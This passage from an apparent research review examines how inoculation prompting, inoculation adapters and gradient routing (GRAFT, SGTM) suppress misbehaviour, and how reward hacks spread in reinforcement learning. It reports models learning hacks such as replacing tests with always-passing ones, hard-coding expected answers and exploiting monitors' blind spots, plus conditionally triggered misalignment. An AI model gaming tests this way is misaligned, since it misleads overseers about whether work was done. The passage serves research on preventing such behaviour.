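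The confidence intervals are too wide to show how much adapters improve on the best earlier methods. The choice of experiments also favours adapters to some extent, because three of the nine used traits that prompts could not reliably elicit. However, for each of the four misalignment experiments, Riché and colleagues chose the best of several prompts or steering vectors but trained only one inoculation adapter.

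### Misbehaviour that returns under related prompts

The main objection to inoculation prompting is that the weights kept after training may still learn the misbehaviour but produce it only in certain contexts. Because the prompt is an input to those weights, they can learn to misbehave more when the input resembles it. If they do, removing the prompt after training makes the misbehaviour harder to see, but the learned response to similar inputs remains in the weights.

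*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments in which misalignment depended on the prompt. In one, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers with harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

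In another experiment, a small part of the training data gave answers that matched Hitler's biography. After training without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers to questions in the same format as those examples. Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But including that sentence at test time raised the rate to almost 100 per cent, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the behaviour back. With a different inoculation prompt, far fewer test prompts triggered the behaviour, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the wording used in training.

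The effect was weaker when the training answers came from the model itself. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, its original training prompt caused misalignment in 11.6 per cent of answers if it had trained on its own responses, and in 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4 per cent after training on answers generated without reasoning and 3.1 per cent after training on answers that included it. When the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the final answers, the rate was 6.3 per cent, so the content of the reasoning explains only part of the improvement. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that these factors help explain why Anthropic reported better results with inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning.

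Some of the apparent suppression may come from testing a model with a different prompt from the one used in training. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026), training with even an irrelevant fixed prompt could keep traits from appearing when that prompt was absent. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt many times during training helped restore the desired traits but also brought back more of the undesired ones.

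This is probably not the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, which closely resembled a successful inoculation prompt but did not mention the undesired behaviour, did not prevent emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that prompts eliciting the trait worked better than placebos in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would be surprising if the models had only learned to misbehave whenever they received it.

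Developers can also weaken the connection between the prompt and the misbehaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) replaced up to half of the answers that followed the inoculation prompt with clean ones. This reduced the undesired trait under that prompt in every experiment, but the method requires clean answers.

Inoculation adapters offer a different solution because the source of the misbehaviour is absent at deployment and so cannot act as a trigger. Riché and colleagues tested their models with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or were about the same subject. In the three main experiments, the plain version produced no new triggers, the gated version produced a few weak ones, and the complementary-gated version produced several clear ones. All were weaker than the triggers from inoculation prompting. The gates may explain the difference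 between versions because they depend on the input. On inputs where the gates weaken the inoculation adapter, the task adapter has more of the undesired trait left to learn and may associate the trait with those inputs.

In two of the experiments, an automated search found no new triggers for the plain or gated versions. Riché and colleagues regard this as weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers. Prompts that openly requested the undesired trait could still bring it out after every form of inoculation. This also happened, to a lesser degree, after fine-tuning on harmless answers, so the researchers suspect that fine-tuning itself had weakened the model's refusals.

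### Matching the source to the misbehaviour

A frozen component helps only if it produces the misbehaviour that training later rewards. Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation adapter with one that had random weights of the same overall size, and the result was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the undesired trait much less than the correct adapter did, and it also reduced the desired trait.

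The two adapters' training examples need to match in behaviour, but not in subject. In all nine experiments, the inoculation adapter learned from a different dataset than the task adapter did. In six of them, Riché and colleagues also trained an inoculation adapter on the same questions as the task adapter, but this did not significantly improve suppression.

Prompts can similarly require developers to know how the model will hack. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that their best prompts for supervised training described the hack quite specifically. General prompts have worked in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own answers in response to the prompt.

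A reward hack can also change during training, and a frozen adapter cannot learn the new one. The always-active weights then receive the full gradient from the new hack, as they do from any hack that a module does not produce. GRAFT, which Ward and colleagues compare with an inoculation adapter, instead lets the module keep learning as new hacks appear.

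## Do unlabelled examples of a misbehaviour train the same component as labelled ones?

Monitors rarely catch every hack. When a monitor misses one, gradient routing applies no mask, and the example updates the always-active weights as well as the module. Deleting the module still removed most of the unwanted behaviour in several experiments where many examples had no label. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which unlabelled examples of a behaviour mostly update the component that labelled examples have already trained. Most of the evidence comes from supervised training, and inoculation would explain much of it equally well.

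### The absorption hypothesis

Cloud and colleagues describe absorption in three steps. First, labelled examples give the module features that are useful for a broader task than the labels cover. The module then contributes to the network's output on related, unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them. Finally, this smaller error keeps the rest of the network from learning the same features. They add that the process may reinforce itself, presumably because the unlabelled examples train the module's features further.

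They proposed this after experiments in which a few labels had wide effects. In one, they trained a model of 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When some of these stories had no label, expand, route and ablate removed more of this ability than retraining without the labelled ones did. The difference remained after they retrained each model on 64 of the stories. Expand, route and ablate also worsened performance on all other stories, especially when they routed more text.

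In another experiment, the labels covered only the word "California". Whenever a model with 303 million parameters had to predict that word, the researchers let the gradient pass through only one number in the model's internal activity, across thirteen of its layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number were variants of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", even though the gradient had not been restricted for those other states. This is weak evidence for absorption, however. Language models tend to give similar output vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so any number aligned with "California" might also align with "Oregon".

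The virology experiment, which routed 20 word-pieces such as "virus" and "DNA" to a small set of neurons in a model of 700 million parameters, is more convincing. The neurons were then deleted, and the model was repaired with a little ordinary text and retrained on two texts about hazardous biology. Its loss on other such texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed word-pieces, the increase on the hazardous biology texts was 0.171, so the deleted neurons had held much more than the ability to predict those pieces.

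DEMix's failure also fits the hypothesis, because its expert for labelled texts does not run on unlabelled texts and so cannot reduce the error on them.

### Three ways to learn less from a missed hack

The hypothesis relies on a smaller error, which is also how inoculation works. Ward and colleagues separate the two by breaking down what the always-active weights learn from missed hacks:

**number of missed hacks × size of the update from each one × share of the update that goes to the always-active weights**

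Inoculation makes the whole update smaller, because the module already makes the hack likely. Absorption, in their narrower sense, sends a larger share of the update to the module. They also describe preempting exploration, which reduces the number of missed hacks because a model that already earns its reward from flagged hacks gains less by trying others. This can happen only in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples.

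Inoculation can occur without absorption in the two-parameter network. Suppose labelled examples have raised *b* to 0.8 while a mask held *a* at zero, and unlabelled examples then train both. The remaining error is 0.2. Because *a* and *b* receive equal gradients, each increases by half of that, and *a* ends at 0.1. Without the labelled examples, *a* would have ended at 0.5.

Absorption appears when each component is a product of two equal weights. Suppose both products start at 0.01 and labelled examples raise *b* to 0.8, as before. Both products then grow by the same factor, so *b* remains 80 times as large as *a*, and *a* ends at 0.012. The growth in *a* removes about 1 per cent of the remaining error instead of half. With the equal-sized steps of an idealised Adam, *a* would end at 0.035, so absorption would be weaker but still present.

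This calculation also shows why the two mechanisms are hard to tell apart. For a given residual, the gradient for *a* does not depend on the size of *b*, so the module's head start makes its own update larger without making the update to *a* smaller. The always-active weight learns less only because the module removes the error sooner. Within a single layer, the same is true of any two adapters whose outputs are added.

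### How much leaks into the kept weights

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the kept weights learn from unlabelled text. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. In each layer, the forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden neurons. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories, so those stories updated the whole network.

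To measure leakage, they first trained a series of ordinary models, each on all the English stories plus a different amount of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. They then deleted the forget parameters from the model trained with SGTM and worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to predict Spanish equally well. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the SGTM model's training data. For data filtering it is 1 by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on all the Spanish the filter misses.

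When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled.

Leakage measures how much data the kept weights have in effect learned from, rather than how much ability they have gained. The first million tokens of a new language probably teach a model far more than a million tokens late in training, so the kept weights may have more than 0.7 per cent of an ordinary model's ability in Spanish. The gap between data and ability could matter a great deal for a reward hack, since a model may need few examples to learn a simple one.

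Leakage was lower in larger models, from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but size may not be the only reason. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, with the same number of stories per step. If most of the leakage happens early, before the forget parameters have specialised, longer training would reduce it as a proportion of all the unlabelled text. The forget parameters were also a smaller fraction of the larger models, because they had the same number of heads and hidden neurons per layer in every model.

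Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, marking harmless text for removal. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering in most settings where the labels missed some of it, and its advantage was especially large when the labels caught between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish. When the labels caught all of it, filtering worked as well as SGTM.

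Their Wikipedia experiment had less tidy labels. Each article had one subject label, so articles about medicine or chemistry could contain a good deal of unlabelled biology. The researchers expressed what each model had lost as a percentage of an ordinary model's training compute:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
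| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A negative figure means that the model did better than an ordinary one, because the compute saved by filtering went to training on other articles. The SGTM model was trained on the medical and chemical articles and still ended up with less knowledge of biology than a model that wasn't. But it also lost much more of the related knowledge than the model trained with the narrower filter. The forget parameters had apparently learned some medicine and chemistry along with the biology. If a module similarly learns skills that resemble a hack, deleting it will remove some of those skills too.

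Roland and colleagues ran a larger test with a model of 400 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They withheld the labels from half of the training data. On unlabelled batches, every module was active and every parameter could learn. After they switched off the modules, the model's loss on the four subjects matched the loss an ordinary model would reach after 60 per cent of its training. The figure was 85 per cent both for filtering and for LoRA adapters trained afterwards on the labelled text.

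The researchers applied the mask only some of the time in this experiment, so the kept weights also learned from about half of the labelled batches. The kept weights trained on a larger share of the sensitive text than the filtered model did, yet learned less from it. This is hard to explain unless the modules affected what the kept weights learned, but it does not show whether the modules shrank the updates or took a larger share of them. Roland and colleagues credit absorption, but say they have not investigated it directly.

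### What gradient norms add

Gradient norms might distinguish the two explanations. In the bilingual model, Spanish text mostly updated the forget parameters, which Shilov and colleagues regard as evidence that absorption occurs. But the retain parameters received updates of similar size from both languages.

These measurements are gradients on test stories, computed with the masks turned off, in a model that had trained with every Spanish story labelled. They show how unlabelled Spanish would update a network that has already separated the languages, but not how the languages separate in a network that trains on unlabelled Spanish from the beginning, when the forget parameters have no advantage.

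The product example helps explain the finding about the retain parameters. In that example, the module's own gradient increases as it grows, without reducing the other component's gradient at a given residual. If the full network predicts both languages about equally well, the retain parameters could receive gradients of similar size from both, even while the forget parameters learn most of the Spanish.

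Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation in small reinforcement learning tasks. They give no figures and describe their evidence for absorption as weak. Their set-up differed from that of Shilov and colleagues in ways that could matter. They used two adapters of the same size on a frozen model that could already write fluently, while Shilov and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch with a very small module.

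Comparisons between types of adapter give indirect evidence. Roland and colleagues compared LoRA adapters with small MLPs in models of 100 million parameters and found little of the difference that Ward and colleagues had seen. But all their training data had labels, so the masks could have produced most of the separation. The nearly equal gradients that LoRA adapters receive from unmasked examples should matter more when labels are missing. The two results are therefore compatible if LoRA's weakness is in absorption, though no experiment has varied both the type of adapter and the proportion of labels.

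### A supervised test with reward hacks

The language and biology experiments concern knowledge. Ward and colleagues tested whether missing labels have a similar effect on reward hacks, using their 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B. Half of the recorded sessions in its training data were hacks. All the sessions came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of advanced language models' work on programming tasks.

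They labelled a random fifth of the hacks, or 10 per cent of all the data. Hacks still made up about 44 per cent of the unlabelled sessions. The masks were the same as in reinforcement learning, and one in a hundred unlabelled sessions trained the retain adapter alone. The dataset was fixed, so the model could not change how often unlabelled hacks appeared in training. This rules out preempting exploration as an explanation.

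After training, the researchers deleted the forget adapter and gave the model 99 new tasks with exploitable checks. They ran the tasks with and without a prompt that told the model to look for a way around the intended solution. A separate language model judged which attempts were hacks.

| Training | Hack rate, ordinary prompt | Hack rate, prompted to hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under about 5% | About 30% |
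| All hacks filtered out | Under about 5% | About 30% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | Under about 5% | About 80% |
| GRAFT | Under about 5% | 0% |

With the ordinary prompt, every method except two gave a low hack rate, including inoculation prompts and gradient ascent, which trains the model away from the labelled hacks. The two exceptions were training on all the data and removing only the labelled hacks. GRAFT also solved fewer tasks honestly with this prompt than the version without routing. The evidence for GRAFT therefore comes from the prompt that asks for hacks, with which it solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

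A rate of zero on 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Each method also had only one training run, so another run might have given a different result.

The hacking rate of zero is surprisingly low compared with perfect filtering, though. If absorption and inoculation had only kept the retain adapter from learning to hack, the model should have hacked on about 30 per cent of tasks when prompted, like the models that had never trained on hacks. The zero rate means that training made the kept weights less likely to produce hacks than before. Perhaps the forget adapter pushed the model too strongly towards hacking, and the honest sessions then trained the retain adapter to counteract this, as when *b* is 2 and *a* falls to −1. Ward and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they note that a model that won't hack when told to is failing to follow instructions,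 which developers may not want.

GRAFT also did better than an inoculation adapter like the one Riché and colleagues use. That adapter learned from the labelled hacks alone and was then frozen while the retain adapter learned from the unlabelled sessions. Ward and colleagues conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter probably does not fully explain GRAFT's success.

That conclusion is fair, but it does not establish absorption. GRAFT's forget adapter learned from all the hacks and the frozen one from only a fifth of them, so GRAFT's may predict new hacks better and reduce the error further. That would be stronger inoculation, with no change in how the remaining update is divided. A more direct test would be to freeze the forget adapter from the end of a GRAFT run and train a new retain adapter beside it. If the new adapter learned as little about hacking as the original retain adapter,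 inoculation would be enough to explain the result.

### Hacks of a kind the monitor never flags

In the experiments with randomly missing labels, the unlabelled examples were the same kind as the labelled ones. A real monitor is more likely to miss particular kinds of hack. Absorption then helps only if the module learns something that the flagged and missed kinds have in common.

Ward and colleagues built small tasks to test this. In one, a model of 135 million parameters answers questions about household objects. On questions about colour, it earns extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". Training with GRAFT taught the whole network to add both the flagged words and "indeed", and deleting the forget adapter removed almost all of both. The retain adapter had also trained alone on some attempts, with a penalty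 for the flagged words but not for "indeed".

The result can depend on which kind of hack the monitor flags. Another task rewarded the same four words in answers to sums, and the monitor caught "indeed" but missed the other three. Before training, 14.7 per cent of answers contained a rewarded word, but only 2.8 per cent were hacks that the monitor would miss. When the researchers swapped the flagged and missed kinds, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60 per cent of the time. Most of the early hacks then had no label, so they probably taught both adapters before the forget adapter was ahead in learning to hack. The same swap made little difference in two other tasks, where the monitor still flagged a substantial share of the hacks.

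A module can also be tested on hacks it had no chance to learn. Ward and colleagues took the eight-billion-parameter models they had trained on the arithmetic game and gave them programming problems from two other collections, HumanEval and LeetCode, in almost the same format as the game.

| Model | Hack rate, HumanEval | Hack rate, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
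| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On HumanEval, most of the hacks replaced the tests with ones that always pass, as in the game. On LeetCode, the model usually wrote the expected answers to the visible tests directly into its solution. That hack is impossible in the arithmetic game, so the forget adapter had learned something more general than how to replace a test. Models trained on the game without any intervention also wrote in the expected answers on 31.2 per cent of LeetCode attempts, but with GRAFT, deleting one adapter brought the rate back to its starting level.

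The habit carried over to only one of five other prompts that looked less like the game. In that one, the model could see the LeetCode tests but not edit them, and it hacked on 40.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.3 per cent before training. In the other four, the hack rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the original model's, and deleting the forget adapter reduced performance on the problems by 3 to 7 points. The results also varied widely between training runs, especially on HumanEval, where the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average.

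These tests support the first step of the absorption hypothesis, that a module can learn features useful beyond its labelled examples. They took place after training, so they do not show where the gradient from a new kind of hack would have gone. The forget adapter would probably have given the kept weights little protection in the formats where it produced no extra hacking.

### Trying to start absorption without labels

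If a module needs only a small lead for absorption to begin, developers might be able to provide that lead without labels. Ward and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment from 2026 that tried this with a four-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems. The model could hack by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests.

The experimenter first replaced the monitor with a steering vector made from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions. Attempts that matched the vector updated a disposable adapter. After training, the experimenter deleted the adapter, and the hack rate was zero, compared with 32.3 per cent without routing. But a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves worked equally well, and even a random direction reduced the hack rate to 9.4 per cent.

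The way the hacks entered the training data explains this. To save time, the experimenter inserted about four ready-made hacks into each batch of 32 attempts for the first 30 steps. The model wrote the other attempts, including the honest solutions. Many unrelated vectors could therefore separate most hacks from honest work merely by detecting text that the model had not written.

When the model had written all the attempts, the vectors identified hacks poorly. The experimenter scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. No vector made without true labels scored above 0.5, and the best vector fitted to true labels scored 0.69.

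The experimenter then dropped the masks and used the hack direction to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, with opposite signs, hoping that the hack would form in the adapter whose weights already responded to it. With both adapters on, the trained model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Deleting the disposable adapter cut the rate by 63 per cent, to 0.195. The experimenter attributed this fall to absorption.

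A control run reversed the signs, so the kept adapter started with the weights meant to attract the hack. If the starting direction had determined where the hack formed, most of the hacking should have remained after the deletion. But the rate was 0.22, which is only 0.025 higher than in the main run. That difference means little with 32 test prompts, so the direction may explain little of the original fall in hacking.

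Deleting half of what the model had learned could account for much of it. The weaker separation of LoRA adapters may also have worked against the idea.

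## What changes when the model generates its own training examples?

In supervised training, developers decide how often each hack appears in the data. In reinforcement learning, a hack can update a component only if the model produces it and earns a reward for it. The rate at which this happens is the model's on-policy exposure to the hack. Every update changes this rate, so as the model produces a hack more often, it also generates more of the examples that reinforce it.

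### Why a rare hack spreads slowly at first

Suppose that the model hacks with probability p on each attempt and otherwise tries to solve the task honestly. Let z be the log-odds of hacking, log(p / (1 − p)). An honest attempt earns an average reward of H, and a hack earns H + r. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each attempt moves z by its reward times the slope of its log-probability. This slope is 1 − p for a hack and −p for an honest attempt. Weighting each term by how often it occurs gives the expected gradient:

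**p × (1 − p) × (H + r) − (1 − p) × p × H = r × p(1 − p)**

The factor 1 − p is the residual, which would also appear in supervised training on examples of the hack. The extra factor p appears because the model can learn only from hacks it produces. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in a small decision problem.

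The gradient is r/4 when p is 50 per cent but only about r/100 when p is 1 per cent, so the model learns a rare hack slowly at first and then faster. With r = 1 and small steps, almost half the time it takes p to rise from 1 to 50 per cent passes before p reaches 2 per cent. The table compares the total time, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, under three kinds of training.

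| Starting hack rate | Supervised training on hacks | Plain policy gradient | GRPO with very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 1,013 | 63 |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equation for GRPO used in the last column. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when hacks are rare, and this speeds up their growth. The column overstates this speedup for groups of sixteen, because most groups contain no rare hacks. For a hack whose frequency p is much lower than one in sixteen, the expected gradient is a little under 4p, so it is again proportional to the hack's frequency.

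The reward gap r also changes during training. If the hack always works and honest attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, r is 0.4. Once honest attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time, r falls to 0.1, and the plain policy gradient pushes towards hacking only a quarter as strongly at the same hack rate.

### What a group of attempts can teach

If the sixteen attempts at a prompt are independent and each has probability p of being a hack, the group contains at least one hack with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. A hack with a rate of 2 per cent therefore appears in about 28 per cent of groups, and one with a rate of 0.8 per cent appears in about 12 per cent. These figures assume the same rate on every prompt. If the hack occurred on only a tenth of the prompts, at a rate of 20 per cent, the average rate would still be 2 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of groups would contain the hack.

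A group of answers to the same prompt produces a gradient only if their rewards differ. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from prompts it always solves or always fails.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the wait for the first group of attempts with mixed rewards to put a lower bound on learning time in a model with one correct and one incorrect response. With b attempts per visit to a prompt and a success rate of p, the average wait is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)ᵇ − pᵇ) visits. For sixteen attempts, this is about 8 visits at a success rate of 0.8 per cent and about 70 at 0.09 per cent.

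Learning also stops when every attempt in a group is a successful hack, because no advantage remains to push the model back towards honest work. A group split between successful hacks and honest solutions also produces no advantage. Training favours a hack on prompts where honest attempts fail, so hacking should spread faster on difficult problems.

### How quickly hacks spread in practice

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) presents three environments in which Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, learns to reward hack. One consists of LeetCode programming problems with a loophole that lets the model supply its own test function.

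An earlier write-up of this environment reports that, before training, the model hacked or tried to hack on 0.09 per cent of attempts, or about once every four training steps at 256 attempts per step. It nevertheless learned to hack within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked on about 79 per cent of attempts at new problems, and on another 14 per cent it solved the problem but still supplied its own test function. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

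In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this loophole and another in 325 training runs, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They recorded the first step in which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A higher initial hack rate did not always make this happen sooner. The same starting model could reach this point at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

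Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 made the model hack earlier in training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva explain that larger groups of attempts are more likely to contain a rare hack. But each training step also included up to four times as many attempts, so the model may not have needed fewer attempts overall to learn the hack.

Starting with easy problems also tended to make hacking appear earlier. The suggested explanation is that this order leaves most of the difficult problems for later in training, when few honest successes compete with hacks. This fits the role of the reward gap in the two-way choice.

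That calculation leaves out how a hack learned on one problem spreads to others, which the *SimHack* simulator includes. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome, and it estimates how reinforcing an outcome on one problem changes those probabilities on the rest. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers predicted when hacking would take over in the larger model, with an average error of 11.3 per cent in the median time. They also used it to choose four problem orders that delayed this point by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four more conventional orders.

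Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, found it much harder to produce hacks. Their *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks in one run were genuine but faulty attempts to solve the problem that passed weak tests.

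EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily generalise a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. In a supervised experiment, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 per cent of new kinds of exploit when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked on about 25 per cent of attempts, but Qwen3 did so on fewer than 5 per cent.

This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the LeetCode model that learned to hack quickly also belongs to the Qwen3 family. In the LeetCode environment, one hack worked on every problem, so successes on different problems reinforced much the same behaviour. In the environment with 26 loopholes, each hack worked on only a small fraction of the problems. The total number of rewarded hacks may matter less than how many of them push the same parameters in the same direction.

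The first hacks may also differ from the ones the model learns later. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, and the hack rate on other kinds of exploit rose from 0.03 to 61 per cent. The model's written reasoning contained no words about exploiting or cheating in 62.5 per cent of successful hacks at an early checkpoint, but in only 16.7 per cent at a later one. Early hacks often looked accidental. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, the first hacks may mostly reinforce ordinary coding features, and a module for deliberate hacking would have little influence on those hacks. But this experiment used supervised training and did not examine which parameters received the gradients.

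### How one hack can crowd out another

Rad and colleagues treat the possible answers to a prompt as a small number of competing modes. Their equations resemble those for natural selection. A mode that the model never produces cannot become more common. Among modes that earn the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually dominates.

Suppose that two hacks start at 2.0 and 1.6 per cent of the model's attempts, both always earn the full reward, and every other attempt fails in the same way. Under the plain policy gradient, the more common hack grows faster because the model produces more examples of it. By the time the two hacks together make up 99 per cent of attempts, the one that started at 2.0 per cent accounts for 89 per cent of all attempts and the other for 10 per cent.

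Initial frequency doesn't always determine which misbehaviour the model learns. In the second *SimHack* environment, the model could earn the reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Faulty algorithms that passed them were fairly common at first, and answers that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This is plausibly because hard-coding works on many problems, whereas each faulty algorithm fits only one. The equations from Rad and colleagues describe one prompt at a time, so they do not include this advantage.

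The same competition underlies what Ward and colleagues call preempting exploration, in which flagged hacks keep a model from learning missed ones. This happens only if developers keep rewarding flagged hacks. Penalizing them removes the competition and makes missed hacks relatively more rewarding.

Crowding out protects GRAFT's two adapters unequally. Let m be the probability of a missed hack, F the probability of a flagged one, and R the average reward of unflagged attempts. If hacks always earn a reward of 1 and the adapters have equal influence, a calculation that ignores the division by the standard deviation gives these pushes towards the missed hack:

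- **Retain adapter:** m(1 − R)
- **Forget adapter:** m(1 − R)(1 − 2F)

Flagged hacks directly weaken the forget adapter's push and reverse it once they make up more than half of all attempts. The retain adapter benefits only indirectly, when missed hacks become rarer and m falls. On this reasoning, crowding out helps the deployed model most if flagged hacks take over early, before the retain adapter has learned much from the missed ones.

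### How hacking can crowd out the intended task

A hack can also prevent a model from learning the task, because training cannot reinforce honest solutions that the model no longer attempts. In an extreme example, the small sorting task, the model tried to copy the list on every prompt. GRAFT could not repair this, because masking gradients does not add honest attempts to the data. Ward and colleagues found that a reward penalty did slightly better on the task, since it changed which attempts were worth making.

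Shared parameters can make the problem worse. Schaul and colleagues analysed a model that had to choose different actions in two situations. One parameter pushed the two choices in opposite directions, so improving one could stall or damage the other. The model often learned one choice first and then made almost no progress for a long time, because it rarely produced the other correct action. A fifth of their simulations passed through an extremely flat plateau.

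These long plateaus largely disappeared when the two situations had separate parameters, when the model explored at random, or when training was supervised. By analogy, if always-active weights learn to hack on some prompts, they could slow the model in learning to behave honestly on others. Using separate adapters would not necessarily prevent this if both run on every prompt, because both would still affect every answer.

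### GRAFT in the arithmetic game

In their largest reinforcement learning experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the arithmetic game. Every prompt allowed several kinds of hack. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced a test with one that always passes, but missed all other hacks.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples from earlier work, which made its early hacking more consistent. Flagged hacks then made up 2.0 per cent of attempts, and the three missed kinds made up 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 per cent (the total in the table below differs slightly because of rounding). At these rates, each collection of new attempts, with 16 attempts at each of 64 prompts, would have contained about 20 flagged hacks and 29 missed ones, so missed hacks were available from the start.

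They ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each other method with three. They measured task performance on a version of the game in which hacking was impossible.

| Model | Attempts that hack | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 60.2% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates, forget adapter deleted | 0.4% | 77.8% |

The paper's text gives GRAFT's improvement on the task as roughly 16 percentage points, but the solve rates in its table differ by 19. The missed kinds of hack did not become common, even before deletion.

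The other methods had these results:

- **No intervention:** two of the three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate fell far below its starting level.
- **Reward penalty:** flagged hacks disappeared, but the model used one of the missed kinds on about 26 per cent of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.
- **Inoculation prompting and preventative steering:** both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and both solved fewer problems than GRAFT.
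- **Training only on the anchor problems:** the model did not learn to hack, but it improved only slightly at the game.
- **GRAFT without routing:** the model solved about as many problems as with GRAFT, but deleting one adapter did not stop the hacking.

The penalty runs give the best evidence for crowding out. They started from the same model as the GRAFT runs and could learn the same hacks that the monitor missed. One of these missed hacks spread when flagged hacks were no longer rewarded, but it did not spread under GRAFT, which left flagged hacks rewarded. A developer who relied on the monitor would have chosen the penalised model because it appeared free of hacks.

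The comparison with inoculation prompting may be less fair than it looks. The researchers tuned the learning rate for GRAFT, the penalty, and preventative steering, but for inoculation prompting they used the rate chosen for training without any intervention. That rate was three times GRAFT's and had led to collapse in two runs without an intervention.

In another version of the game, only half of the prompts allowed hacks. The other prompts stated that the program would ignore changes to the test file and grade only the arithmetic expression. All methods then reached roughly the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and the task. Even if the model always hacked when it could, it could still practise honest solutions on the other half of the prompts. Much of GRAFT's advantage in the original game may therefore depend on hacking being possible on every prompt.

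Some differences between the methods carried over to LeetCode problems presented in a similar format. The original model hard-coded the expected answers on 8.8 per cent of attempts. After training on the game, the rate was 28.8 per cent with a penalty, 23.0 per cent with inoculation prompting, 34.7 per cent with preventative steering and 7.6 per cent with GRAFT. GRAFT had an advantage because its anchor problems also came from LeetCode, but the version without routing used the same anchors and still hard-coded answers on 19.1 per cent of attempts.

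### Six small tasks with different blind spots

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters on six artificial tasks. Half of the prompts in each task allowed hacks, and some feature of the prompt indicated which ones did. The monitor always missed some hacks. The table gives the share of attempts that contained hacks before training.

| Task | Hack | All hacks | Missed hacks |
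|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a phrase once | Repeat it | 0.3% | 0.2% |
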